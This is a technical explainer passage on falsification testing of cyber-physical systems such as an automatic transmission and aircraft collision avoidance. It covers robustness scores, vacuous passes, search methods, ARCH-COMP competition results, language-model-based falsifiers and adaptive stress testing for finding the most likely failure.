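A drawback of causation distance is that it can jump suddenly as a signal changes. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rewards to train controllers to satisfy requirements, and adds a smooth approximation to deal with the jumps.

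### Passing because the condition never arose

A requirement of the form "if A then B" passes whenever A doesn't happen. Such a pass is *vacuous*, meaning it gives no evidence about B. For example, every run in which the engine reaches 3,000 rpm satisfies AT6a, however fast the car goes. According to Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, most specifications in industry have this form, requiring that some trigger always lead to some response.

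One of the competition's fuel-control requirements shows how many simulations this can waste. It applies only after the accelerator pedal moves from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or the reverse, within 0.05 seconds. From one to five seconds afterwards, the ratio of air to fuel must be within 0.8% of its target. The pedal holds ten constant settings in turn over 50 seconds, all below 61.2 degrees, and only movements after the first 11 seconds count. If a program picks the settings uniformly at random, about 53% of its runs contain no such movement and so don't test the controller's response.

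Ordinary robustness at least guides the search towards the trigger here. A run that holds the pedal at 30 degrees scores 21.2 regardless of the fuel mixture, and the score falls as the pedal settings get closer to the required jump. When the trigger is a discrete event such as a gear shift, the score may not even fall as the inputs get closer to causing it.

Testers can detect vacuous passes by changing the specification. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) explains that vacuity checks alter one part of a formula to see whether it affects the verdict. For instance, a tester could replace AT6a's speed limit with a condition that is always false. The run at 4,500 rpm would still pass, so the speed limit played no part in its verdict. Counting these passes separately keeps them from being mistaken for evidence about the response.

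The search can restrict its scoring of the response to moments when the trigger holds, as the bandit method does when it works on that half of a requirement. One requirement that Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini tested is that whenever the car is in third gear, its speed must be above a certain minimum. Their program scores the speed only while the car is in third gear. Across several choices of the minimum, it succeeded in 29.2 of 30 attempts on average, compared with 20.2 for Breach. If the car never enters third gear, however, the program has nothing to score. The method works only when the trigger is fairly easy to reach and the hard part is making the response fail at the same time.

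### Adding a hand-written score

An engineer who knows how to trigger a requirement could simply tell the search. ATheNA's combined score does this with a weighted average,

w × robustness + (1 − w) × hand-written score,

where the engineer chooses w between 0 and 1. For AT6a, ATheNA's developers set w to 0.6. Their own score favours an average throttle near 45% and light braking, which plausibly gets the car moving without racing the engine. ATheNA then needed about 131 simulations on average, somewhat fewer than random sampling's 157. A weighted average can bring back the scale problem, though, unless the two scores have similar ranges.

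A hand-written score can also mislead the search. For the requirement on fourth gear, the developers gave robustness no weight and favoured throttle settings that rise and then fall, with brake settings that fall and then rise. Under the free input rules, ATheNA found no violation in any of its ten searches, while random sampling found a violation in three of ten.

The main objection to these scores is the reverse-engineering behind them. Participants in the competition are expected to justify their input settings from the problem's specification, without adding knowledge about the solutions, and it's hard to see why scores should be treated differently. When ATheNA does well, it is partly because people had already studied how the model fails, so its results are a poor guide to how it would perform on a real black box. The objection is much weaker when ATheNA is used in practice, since a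 manufacturer's engineers often know their own system and have no reason not to use that knowledge in testing.

### When the requirement itself is wrong

These remedies all help a search find violations of the specification as written, but they don't help if the specification leaves out what matters. Canedo describes an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft had to fly a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped loop over a fixed point. The aircraft flew a stable loop of the right shape 8.5 nautical miles from that point and never crossed it. A set of automated checks for holding patterns passed throughout because they all concerned the order of the loop's legs, not the aircraft's position. A search for the lowest score on those checks would therefore not have been guided toward this flight.

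A check can also get its expected value from the software it is testing. One of Canedo's checks required the width of the loop to be within 6% of the expected width. Canedo deliberately changed a speed in the software from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank the loop by 24%, but the check still passed because it had calculated the expected width with the same software, at the same wrong speed. No input could have exposed the fault. When Canedo replaced values taken from the software with independent ones, without adding any checks, the number of planted faults that the checks caught rose from 12 to 21 out of 46. These figures come from one simulator, whose software and checks Canedo wrote.

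Canedo suspects a similar weakness in the competition's fuel-control requirements, which limit a quantity that the model under test itself calculates. If a fault distorted the air-fuel ratio and its target together, the difference between them could stay within 0.8% no matter how the driver moved the pedal. Canedo hasn't planted faults in that model to test this hypothesis.

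## How do falsifiers choose the next input, and which find failures soonest?

Every falsifier proposes an input, runs the simulator, scores the run and uses the score to propose another input. It repeats these steps until a run violates the specification or it has used up its *simulation budget*, the number of runs it may make. Falsifiers differ mainly in how they propose the next input.

A falsifier can choose its next input by refining or exploring. *Refining* means making a small change to a promising input. If an AT1 run scores 10 because the car peaked at 110, slightly more throttle will probably lower the score. But a falsifier that accepts only improvements eventually reaches a *local minimum*, an input that no small change improves, and that input may still pass. *Exploring* means trying inputs unlike any so far. This can lead the search away from a local minimum, but most of these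 inputs will be no better than random guesses.

### Moving from one input to the next

*Simulated annealing* keeps one current input and repeatedly makes a random change to it. If the changed input scores lower, it becomes the current one. If it scores higher, the program may still move to it, with probability

exp(−β × (new score − current score)),

where β is a positive number that normally rises during the search. Suppose the current input scores 10 and the changed one scores 12. The program accepts the worse input about 37% of the time when β is 0.5, but only about 2% of the time when β is 2. It therefore explores at first and mostly refines later.

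The changes also have to stay within the permitted range. Corso and colleagues describe a method called *hit and run*, which picks a random direction, calculates how far the input can move that way before any value leaves its range, and picks a random distance up to that limit. This can be slow near the edge of the range. If one throttle setting is already at 99, a direction that raises it allows only a tiny step, so the brake can barely change either. A later version picks a separate distance for each value, which should help on requirements like AT1, whose counterexamples lie at the edge.

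*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) works with a batch of inputs instead of one. It draws them at random from a multivariate normal distribution, which forms a cloud around a central point, then simulates them all and ranks them by score. Next, it moves the centre towards the best inputs and stretches the cloud in the directions that led to low scores. On AT1, the best inputs in an early batch would tend to have more throttle and less brake than the rest, so the next batch would shift further in that direction. The cloud grows while the centre keeps moving in one direction and shrinks when successive moves cancel out.

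CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so 1, 2 and 300 have the same effect as 1, 2 and 3. It is ForeSee's only optimiser because ForeSee's developers found that it outperformed the others. ATheNA uses simulated annealing.

Both methods need only one number from the simulator for each input, so they work even when its internal state is hidden. But they search over complete inputs, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the run.

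### Predicting the score of untried inputs

*Bayesian optimisation* uses all the earlier runs to predict the scores of inputs that nobody has simulated. The usual model, a *Gaussian process*, gives each untried input a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is small near inputs already simulated and larger further away. A rule then weighs the two. One common rule chooses the input with the lowest value of

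predicted score − κ × uncertainty,

where κ sets how much the program favours exploring. Suppose input A has a predicted score of 8 and an uncertainty of 1, while input B has a predicted score of 15 and an uncertainty of 10. With κ = 2, the values are 6 and −5, so the program tries B. With κ = 0.5, they are 7.5 and 10, so it tries A.

Finding the input with the lowest value requires its own search, but that search uses only the predictions and runs no simulations, so the method suits slow simulators. It can also handle simulators that give slightly different results each time. However, Gaussian processes scale badly when inputs contain many numbers or there are many past runs to learn from.

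Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, used a form of Bayesian optimisation in the competition. It samples 100 inputs before it starts predicting, and it tries to falsify all of a model's requirements together. It uses at most 1,500 simulations for the whole model, whereas the other tools could use 1,500 for each requirement, so the failures it found are harder to compare with theirs.

### Searching a copy of the system

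A falsifier can also learn an approximate copy of the system, called a *surrogate model*, and search that instead. ARIsTEO does this and is meant for models that take hours to simulate once. In the competition, it ran the real model once to build the first surrogate, then searched the surrogate for an input that causes a failure. It tries any such input on the real model. If the real model passes, the failure was *spurious*, and ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the surrogate before searching again.

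ARIsTEO's surrogate predicts each output as a weighted sum of the last two outputs and two earlier inputs, which is quick to compute but crude. ARIsTEO never found a violation of AT1 in the competition, perhaps because the margin is so narrow that a small error in the surrogate could hide the violation.

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains how FReaK makes better use of its surrogate. FReaK describes the system with up to 20 new quantities, chosen so that each changes almost linearly from one step to the next, a technique named after the Koopman operator. Linear models are much easier to analyse, so FReaK can compute the set of states the surrogate can reach under the permitted inputs. It then combines this set with the STL formula in an optimisation problem, and a standard solver finds the run with the lowest robustness.

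FReaK simulates that run's input on the real system. If the system passes, FReaK retrains the surrogate on the new data and repeats the calculation. It needs the output signals and the formula as well as the score, but it gets much more from each simulation. In 2025 it found a violation of AT1 in all ten searches, after an average of 4.8 simulations.

FlexiFal's surrogate is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a predicted robustness. The program looks for the branch with the lowest prediction and tries inputs from it. Its developers set the size of the initial dataset by trial and error, making it as small as they could while still finding failures. The simulation counts they report may therefore leave out much of the effort spent finding that size.

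### Learning a machine with a finite number of states

FalCAuN's surrogate is a *Mealy machine*, a finite-state machine that reads an input symbol, produces an output symbol and moves to a new state at each step. For the transmission, FalCAuN allows only three throttle settings (0, 50 and 100) and two brake settings (0 and 325), at points two seconds apart. That leaves six possible inputs at each point, or about 60 million sequences of ten inputs. FalCAuN also turns the outputs into symbols, which record facts such as whether the speed is above or below 120.

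*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) describes how the tool FalCAuN chooses inputs. FalCAuN first simulates a number of input sequences and builds a state machine that reproduces the results. A *model checker*, a program that examines every path through such a machine, then looks for a path that violates the specification. If it finds one, FalCAuN runs the same inputs on the real system. The search ends if the system also fails. Otherwise, the difference between the system's behavior and the machine's shows where the machine needs correcting.

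If the model checker finds that the machine satisfies the specification, FalCAuN looks for inputs on which the machine and the real system disagree. Earlier versions of this method searched at random. Waga improved on this by searching for inputs with low robustness, because any input that makes the real system violate the specification must also expose an error in a machine that satisfies it.

The machine doesn't depend on the requirement, so FalCAuN can reuse it for other requirements. In 2026, FalCAuN found a violation of AT1 in all ten of its searches, after 448 simulations on average. The coarse settings helped here because full throttle was one of only three choices. They would seriously hinder the search if a requirement failed only at a throttle of, say, 37.

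### Building the input piece by piece

The remaining methods choose an input one piece at a time. *Monte Carlo tree search* does this with a tree of partial inputs. Zhang and colleagues combine it with the hill climbing described earlier. They divide the run into equal time segments and each input's range into regions. With two regions each for throttle and brake, the first segment has four options, such as "high throttle, low brake". Each leads to four options for the second segment, and so on.

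The tree search picks the regions, and hill climbing picks exact values within them. The program tries every option at a branch once, and after that it picks the option with the highest value of

(1 − r/r_max) + c × √(2 ln N / n),

where r is the lowest robustness found so far under that option, r_max is the highest such value anywhere in the tree, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of visits to the option, and c is a constant. The first part favours options that have led to low scores. The second favours options that the program has rarely tried.

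Suppose a branch has had 20 visits and r_max is 40. One option has reached a robustness of 10 in 12 visits, and another has reached 30 in two. With c = 0.2, their values are about 0.89 and 0.60, so the program returns to the first. With c = 1, they are about 1.46 and 1.98, so it tries the second. ForeSee uses the same kind of search with c = 0.2, but its tree represents the parts of the formula instead of segments of time.

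The *rapidly exploring random trees* technique, which comes from robot path planning, builds a tree of simulated states. The program picks a random target state, such as a car at a certain position and speed, finds the closest state it has already reached, and tries a disturbance that might move the simulation from there toward the target. This spreads the search over many different situations. But the program needs access to the simulator's state and a way to return to earlier states, either directly or by replaying the run from the start.

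*Reinforcement learning* produces a *policy* rather than a single input. A policy is a rule that picks the next disturbance based on the current state. CRLFal trains two neural networks: the *actor*, which picks the next piece of throttle and brake input, and the *critic*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training. Corso and colleagues warn that such methods can need many simulations and that their training is sometimes fragile. They also describe a variant that doesn't need the simulator's state because its network keeps track of the disturbances so far.

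The methods need different things from the simulator:

| Method | Example | What it needs from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing, CMA-ES | ATheNA, ForeSee | a score for each complete run |
| Bayesian optimisation | Ψ-TaLiRo | a score for each complete run |
| Surrogate of the system's behaviour | ARIsTEO, FReaK | the output signals |
| Automata learning | FalCAuN | the output at every step, from the same starting point each time |
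| Random trees over states | (none in the competition) | the state, and a way to return to it |
| Reinforcement learning | CRLFal | usually the output after each piece of input, before choosing the next |

Zhang and colleagues' tree search belongs with the first two rows, because it simulates a complete input every time and needs only the score.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP measures how many simulations a tool needs to find a violation. Each tool searches ten times per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per search. Khandait and colleagues report how many of a tool's searches succeeded (its *falsification rate*) and the average number of simulations in those searches.

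The average leaves out failed searches, so it can make a tool that often fails look better than it is. Under the free input rules, random sampling found a violation of the first-gear requirement in one search out of ten, after 923 simulations. The other nine searches used 1,500 each, so finding that one violation took 14,423 simulations in total.

These are some results of the eight tools that took part in 2026, under the constrained input rules, with the average number of simulations in brackets:

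| Requirement | Random sampling | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Fourth gear for 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (119) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| AT6b | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| NN (levitating magnet) | 10 (277) | 10 (53) | not entered | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |
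| CC5 (five cars) | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |

The organisers named no winner. Different tools did best on different requirements, several were run on only some of the benchmarks, and some needed separate tuning for each experiment. CRLFal arguably had the best results on the benchmarks it was run on. It found a violation in all ten searches for each of the ten transmission requirements, with averages between 13 and 53 simulations and a limit of only 100 per search, but random sampling was faster on three of the ten requirements.

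The 2026 results are a poor guide to progress since 2025 because FReaK, the strongest tool in 2025, did not enter. Under the free rules in 2025, FReaK found violations in all ten searches for each of the 21 requirements it attempted. One of these requires a steam condenser's pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5, and no other tool found a violation of it. Ψ-TaLiRo's developers submitted no new results in 2026, so the organisers reused those from 2025.

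FReaK's results also depended on the input rules. For CC4, a requirement on the gap between the last two of five cars, it needed about 177 simulations under the free rules and 1,350 under the constrained ones.

### How well random sampling does

Falsifiers often fail to beat random sampling by a wide margin, even though random sampling ignores the scores. Khandait and colleagues note that nobody ran random sampling on four of those 21 requirements under the free rules. On 12 of the other 17, it found violations in all ten searches. On ten of those 12, it needed fewer than 80 simulations on average. On CC5, its average of 28.5 was lower than that of any tool entered in 2025.

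The budget explains much of this. If one input in 500 violates a requirement, a random search of 1,500 simulations has about a 95% chance of finding a violation. Almost every tool will therefore succeed nine or ten times out of ten on any requirement that fails at least that often. Corso and colleagues point out that engineers often test systems late in development, when failures can be extremely rare. A tool's results on the easy requirements are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a mature system. They still show how many simulations it saves, which matters if each one takes an hour.

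The requirements that random sampling rarely or never violates are more informative. Under the free rules, these are AT1, the requirements on first and fourth gear, CC4, and CCx, another five-car requirement, under which each car must stay more than 7.5 behind the one in front.

Even AT1 is easier than its results suggest. Random sampling almost never picks several values near the ends of their ranges at once, but a random search could do so by setting each of the ten numbers in the running example to either its lowest or its highest value. Only the first four throttle points and the first two brake points affect the first 20 seconds, so only 2^6 = 64 combinations matter, and one of them is full throttle with no brake. This search would need about 64 simulations on average to find it, far fewer than ForeSee's 473.

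Some falsifiers deliberately favour extreme values. Las Vegas tree search, another method that Corso and colleagues describe, tries long, extreme disturbances before shorter, milder ones. The competition's baseline doesn't favour extremes, so a tool may beat it on AT1 just by trying the ends of the input ranges.

### LLM-Falsifier

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented LLM-Falsifier, which uses a large language model to propose the next input. The prompt includes what each number represents, such as "throttle", so the model can use the meaning of those words.

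The prompt contains the STL formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the names of the outputs that the formula mentions. It also lists the ten most recent tests, each with its input, its robustness, the outputs at the control points, and the critical time with the values at that moment. The language model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and the program adds the result to the prompt. There are no initial random tests, so the model chooses even the first input.

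LLM-Falsifier was tested on 21 requirements under the free rules, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini with high reasoning effort. Each search was limited to 100 simulations instead of 1,500 to save money. The ranking compared tools by falsification rate, then by average number of simulations, and included FReaK's 2025 results. LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six requirements, including AT1, its first simulation violated the requirement in every search.

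These are its results on some of the easier and harder requirements, in the same format as before:

| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| AT6b | 10 (251.3) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (4.7) |
| CCx | 7 (338.1) | 10 (110.5) | 10 (9.0) |
| CC4 | 0 | 10 (176.7) | 5 (58.6) |
| NN | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| First gear for 2.5 seconds | 1 (923.0) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
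| Fourth gear for 2.5 seconds | 3 (932.0) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
| Steam condenser | not run | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

LLM-Falsifier's most impressive result is probably on CCx, where random sampling sometimes found no violation even with 1,500 simulations and FReaK needed about 12 times as many simulations as LLM-Falsifier. Ten of LLM-Falsifier's 14 first places were on easier requirements that random sampling also violated every time, although LLM-Falsifier usually needed far fewer simulations.

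With gpt-5-mini, it found no violation of four requirements: the two on gears, the one on the steam condenser, and a variant of NN with a looser tolerance. The smaller budget may explain some of these misses, since random sampling rarely violated the gear requirements even with 1,500 simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also point to plateaus in the robustness of the gear requirements, where the language model has no more guidance than other methods.

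In the NN benchmark, a neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet, which must settle near its target after the target changes. LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one search out of ten. The budget doesn't explain this result, because random sampling needed 38.6 simulations on average and so would succeed within 100 about 93% of the time. The language model's choices were worse than random ones, and knowing what the signals mean evidently didn't help.

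### What the extra information contributes

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also removed information from the prompt to see how much each part helped. They used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, with low reasoning effort. The barest prompt contained only numbered inputs, their ranges, and the robustness of earlier tests. The next added the inputs' names and the specification, the third added the outputs, and the full prompt added the critical times.

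| Information in the prompt | AT1 | AT6a | AT6b | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 9 (25.2) | 7 (42.6) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (12.0) |
| + names and specification | 10 (1.4) | 9 (33.9) | 9 (50.7) | 5 (59.0) |
| + outputs | 10 (1.4) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (14.2) | 4 (49.5) |
| + critical times | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.7) | 10 (9.3) | 7 (29.0) |

For AT1, the names and the specification account for nearly all of the improvement. The two AT6 requirements are harder to falsify because the car has to gain speed while the engine stays slow. Past outputs helped more here because they show the model how far each attempt was from meeting each of these two conditions.

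On CC5, however, the names and the specification made the results much worse. The tester controls only the first car in this benchmark, and the requirement concerns how the gap between the last two cars must respond to the gap between the first two. The name "throttle" is little help in working out how to violate that requirement. The model may have formed a plausible but wrong theory and so avoided inputs that it would otherwise have tried.

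Even without names or a specification, the barest version found a violation of AT1 in nine searches out of ten, while random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations. This is most likely because language models tend to try round numbers and the ends of ranges, and inputs of that kind violate AT1. A similar tendency may explain the result on NNx, a requirement on the same magnet with a much narrower range of targets. The barest version violated NNx on the first simulation every time, although the model was given only the number of inputs and their ranges.

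Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examined the reasoning of a third model, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of its GPT-5 models. On AT1, its reasoning included "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed," and it proposed full throttle with no brake. On AT6a, its reasoning correctly identified the need for high vehicle speed early on with low engine speed. These examples fit the idea that the models reason from the names, but they don't show how gpt-5-mini reached its answers.

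### The cost of each proposal

Simulation counts leave out the time a tool spends choosing inputs. With gpt-5-mini, each round on the transmission took 81.8 seconds on average. LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3 rounds to violate AT6a, or about four and a half minutes. Random sampling needed 74.4 simulations, so it would be quicker if each simulation took less than about four seconds. If each took an hour, LLM-Falsifier would save almost three days.

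The cheaper models were faster (10.9 seconds a round for gpt-5-nano and 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b) but less reliable on hard requirements. On CCx, gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten searches, gpt-5-nano in one and gpt-oss-20b in none. All the experiments cost around $100 in total.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest using a language model to explore and a numerical method to refine. Their results support this, since LLM-Falsifier usually found a failure within ten simulations when it succeeded at all. A tester could run it for ten simulations and, if it has found no failure, switch to a tool like FReaK.

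### GLLMPro

GLLMPro, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, also uses a language model to propose inputs. It requests up to eight at a time from GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort. The prompt includes the requirement, the original signal names and the robustness of earlier tests. Khandait and colleagues don't say whether it also includes past outputs or critical times. The program discards malformed, out-of-range and repeated proposals before simulation, and these don't count towards its budget of 1,500 simulations.

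The model also outputs the earlier test that each proposal builds on and a short reason for the proposal. An engineer can later use these links to see whether the search mostly explored or refined.

GLLMPro's results follow much the same pattern as LLM-Falsifier's. GLLMPro found a violation of AT1 on the first simulation in all ten searches. On the fourth-gear requirement it succeeded every time but needed 161 simulations, compared with 48 for random sampling. On CC5 it succeeded in seven searches, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. Its larger budget seems to have helped on NN, where it succeeded every time but took 158 simulations on average, more than LLM-Falsifier's limit of 100.

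The two tools' numbers aren't directly comparable, because GLLMPro ran under the constrained rules and used a different model. Both models are from the GPT-5 family, which dates from August 2025, so newer models may well do better.

### Whether the models had seen the benchmarks

A language model's training data could have included descriptions of AT1, or even inputs that violate it, because the competition's benchmarks are public. The competition's public repository contains the models and the results of checking past entries. The transmission comes from an example by MathWorks, the company that makes Matlab, and researchers have used it to test falsifiers for more than a decade.

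Neither Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues nor Khandait and colleagues report a test of whether a model remembers the benchmark or works out the answer. The experiment that removed information from the prompt can't settle this, because names such as "throttle" and formulas such as AT1's would help in either case.

Some evidence suggests that the models were not simply recalling failing inputs from their training data. AT1 is easy to solve by reasoning, and the open-weight model's explanation solves it that way. The gear requirements appear in the same public papers as AT1, yet gpt-5-mini never violated the ones on first and fourth gear, and gpt-oss-20b violated them only once in 20 searches, on fourth gear. Models that were recalling failing inputs should have done better. But a model could still have learned general facts about a benchmark, such as which inputs matter most, without memorizing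 any exact input.

A manufacturer testing a private system would still benefit from the model's knowledge of what a throttle does, but not from its recall of the benchmark. Researchers could test for recall by keeping the familiar names and changing the system's behaviour, for example by making the engine respond differently above a certain speed. They could also use systems written after the model's training ended.

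The competition has five synthetic benchmarks, generated by a program for the 2025 edition, whose outputs have names with no physical meaning, such as b₁ and b₂. A language model that does well on these benchmarks can't be relying on what the names mean. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues didn't include them in their tests.

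## How does searching for the most likely failure differ from searching for any failure?

A falsifier stops at its first counterexample, even if the events in it would almost never happen in operation. An engineer may learn little from such a result. An oncoming driver, for example, can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, and no software could prevent the crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* points out that in many settings some failure of this kind is nearly always reachable, so it makes more sense to search for the most likely one.

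That question needs a disturbance model, which gives every sequence of disturbances x a probability density p(x). The *most likely failure* is then the solution to

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ,

where f(x) is the run that x produces and ψ is the specification. A falsifier's whole task appears here as the constraint. When this kind of search finds a counterexample, it keeps it as the best so far and goes on looking for a likelier one. It has no natural stopping point, because a black-box program can't tell whether a likelier failure exists. In practice it stops when the simulation budget runs out.

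The transmission requirement AT1 has no most likely failure, because the competition specifies ranges for the throttle and brake but no probabilities. Defining one would require a model of how people drive.

### A car that brakes on ten distance readings

Suppose a car approaching a stopped truck measures the distance ten times and uses the average to decide when to brake. Each reading has an error, which is positive if the truck seems further away than it is. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The car crashes if the average error is at least 1 metre, which means the ten errors add up to 10 metres or more.

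The logarithm of the density of ten errors e₁ to e₁₀ is

−(e₁² + … + e₁₀²) / 2,

after dropping a constant that is the same for every sequence. The robustness is 10 minus the sum of the errors. (A sum of exactly 10 counts as a crash, so a robustness of zero is a failure here.) Three sequences that crash the car look very different on these two measures:

| Errors | Sum | Robustness | Log density |
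|---|---|---|---|
| One error of 10, nine of 0 | 10 | 0 | −50 |
| Ten errors of 1 | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| Ten errors of 5 | 50 | −40 | −125 |

The first two have the same robustness, but the second has a density e^45 (about 3.5 × 10^19) times as high. The third is by far the deepest violation and also the least likely.

Ten errors of 1 are the most likely failure. For any given sum of errors, the total of their squares is smallest when the errors are equal, and that minimum grows as the sum rises above 10. This car is therefore most likely to crash from a run of ordinary errors that are all in the same direction.

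Minimizing robustness would not lead a search to the most likely failure. Raising any error by 1 lowers the robustness by 1, whether the error was 0 or 9, although the step from 0 to 1 lowers the log density by only 0.5 and the step from 9 to 10 lowers it by 9.5. A falsifier that ignored the disturbance model and drew each error uniformly from −10 to 10 would find crashes quickly, in about 29% of its runs, but these counterexamples would typically have a log density of around −170.

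Low robustness doesn't mean that a failure is likely. The robustness can still be worth knowing, since a car that misjudges the distance by 5 metres may hit the truck much harder than one that misjudges it by 1 metre.

### Combining the margin and the likelihood

A search for the most likely failure still needs the margin to guide it from passing runs to failing ones, because maximising likelihood alone would lead it to runs in which nothing goes wrong. Corso and colleagues describe a two-part score for the search to minimise. A passing run receives its ordinary score, such as its robustness, and a failing run receives −p(x), where p(x) is the run's likelihood. Minimising this score leads the search first to a failure and then to more likely failures.

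A simpler alternative adds the two together for every run, as in

robustness − λ × p(x),

where λ is a positive number that the tester chooses. The Stanford AI Lab notes that this may be easier to optimise in practice. *Policy Validation* (2022), a textbook chapter, gives a similar trade-off that uses the logarithm of the likelihood, which avoids working with extremely small numbers.

λ is hard to choose. With the logarithm, the best score in the braking example comes from ten equal errors of 1/λ. If λ is 2, each error is 0.5, and the car doesn't crash. If λ is 0.5, each error is 2, and the car crashes with a log density of −20, far below the −5 of the most likely crash. Only λ = 1 finds the most likely crash, and a tester would have to know that crash already to know that 1 is the right value.

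### The reward in adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* is the best-known method for finding the most likely failure. It models testing as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step, a decision-maker observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Here the decision-maker is the testing program, the state might be the positions and speeds of a car and a pedestrian, and the action is the next disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's direction.

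The program tries to maximise its total reward over a run. *Adaptive Stress Testing* defines the reward like this:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run continues | log p(x given s), the log density of disturbance x in the current state s |
| The run ends in a failure | a fixed bonus, zero or higher |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |

Adding the logarithms of densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the step rewards add up to the log density of the whole sequence. Every failing run gets the same bonus, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure. The bonus doesn't depend on how severe the violation is. A run in which two aircraft come within 490 feet of each other gets the same bonus as one in which they collide, if both count as failures.

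The log density needs a minus sign when it is used as a cost, because a program minimises cost and would otherwise search towards the least likely disturbances. Corso and colleagues print the cost without the minus sign.

The bonus also has to be large enough for a crash to outscore a safe run. In the braking example, suppose the miss distance is the amount by which the sum of the errors falls short of 10. With a bonus of zero, a run without errors scores −10, and the crash caused by one error of 10 scores −50. A program that had found only these two would keep the safe run. With a bonus of 100, the crash scores 50 and replaces the safe run. The likelier crash, with ten errors of 1, would score 95.

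*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* gets the same effect with a heavy penalty for ending without a failure. In its example of a car approaching a crosswalk, the penalty is 100,000 plus 10,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. *Policy Validation* starts with an infinite penalty, which represents the problem exactly but creates another plateau, because every passing run gets the same score. The chapter therefore suggests relaxing the penalty to one related to the miss distance.

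### Choosing disturbances through random seeds

When the simulator's state is inaccessible, as in the aircraft tests mentioned earlier, *Adaptive Stress Testing* controls only the simulator's *seeds*, the numbers that start its random number generator. At each step, the program picks a seed, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator then advances and returns the disturbance's likelihood, the miss distance, and whether a failure has occurred. The same seed always gives the same draw in the same situation, so the program can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

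The program chooses among seeds by Monte Carlo tree search. As in the tree search described earlier, it balances seeds that have led to high rewards against seeds it has rarely tried. Seeds are only labels, and seed 41 has nothing in common with seed 42, so the program can't improve a seed by changing it slightly and has to try new ones.

If the search tried a new seed on every visit, it could not identify which ones were good. It therefore limits the number of seeds at each point in the tree to about 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to that point. After 100 visits, it will have tried about 25 seeds and returned to some of them several times. Beyond the edge of the tree, it completes each run with random seeds. It also records the best complete run so far, since that run often includes a lucky random ending that the tree doesn't store.

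Drawing disturbances from the disturbance model keeps the search away from implausible ones. In the braking example, the generator would produce an error of 10 or more less than once in 10^23 readings. Errors of 1 or more occur in about one reading in six, and the tree search tries to combine enough of them to cause a failure.

### Neural networks as testers

When the program has access to the state, it can instead use deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose which disturbance to apply in each state. In the crosswalk example, the car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second while a pedestrian walks towards the road at 1 metre per second. The network controls the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors.

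In that example, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* bases the reward on the *Mahalanobis distance* rather than the exact log-likelihood. For a single quantity, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The log density of normal errors falls with the square of the distance, so leaving out the square can change which failure scores best. One error of 10 standard deviations and ten errors of 1 both have a total distance of 10, so they would receive the same reward even though their densities differ enormously.

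A neural network with a memory can also cope when part of the state is hidden. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, test a ship in a simulator that combines components from different suppliers, whose internal workings may be hidden. Their network uses past observations to steer several other ships towards a collision with the ship under test. Its reward discourages abrupt changes of course so that the other ships behave realistically. The researchers report that the trained network worked across different traffic situations and that they could also use it against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

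### Testing an aircraft collision avoidance system

The most detailed published use of adaptive stress testing concerns ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It is the successor to TCAS, which large passenger aircraft must already carry. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS follows many hand-written rules, while ACAS X looks up the best advice in a table that its designers computed in advance. RTCA, an American standards body, accepted ACAS X in 2018.

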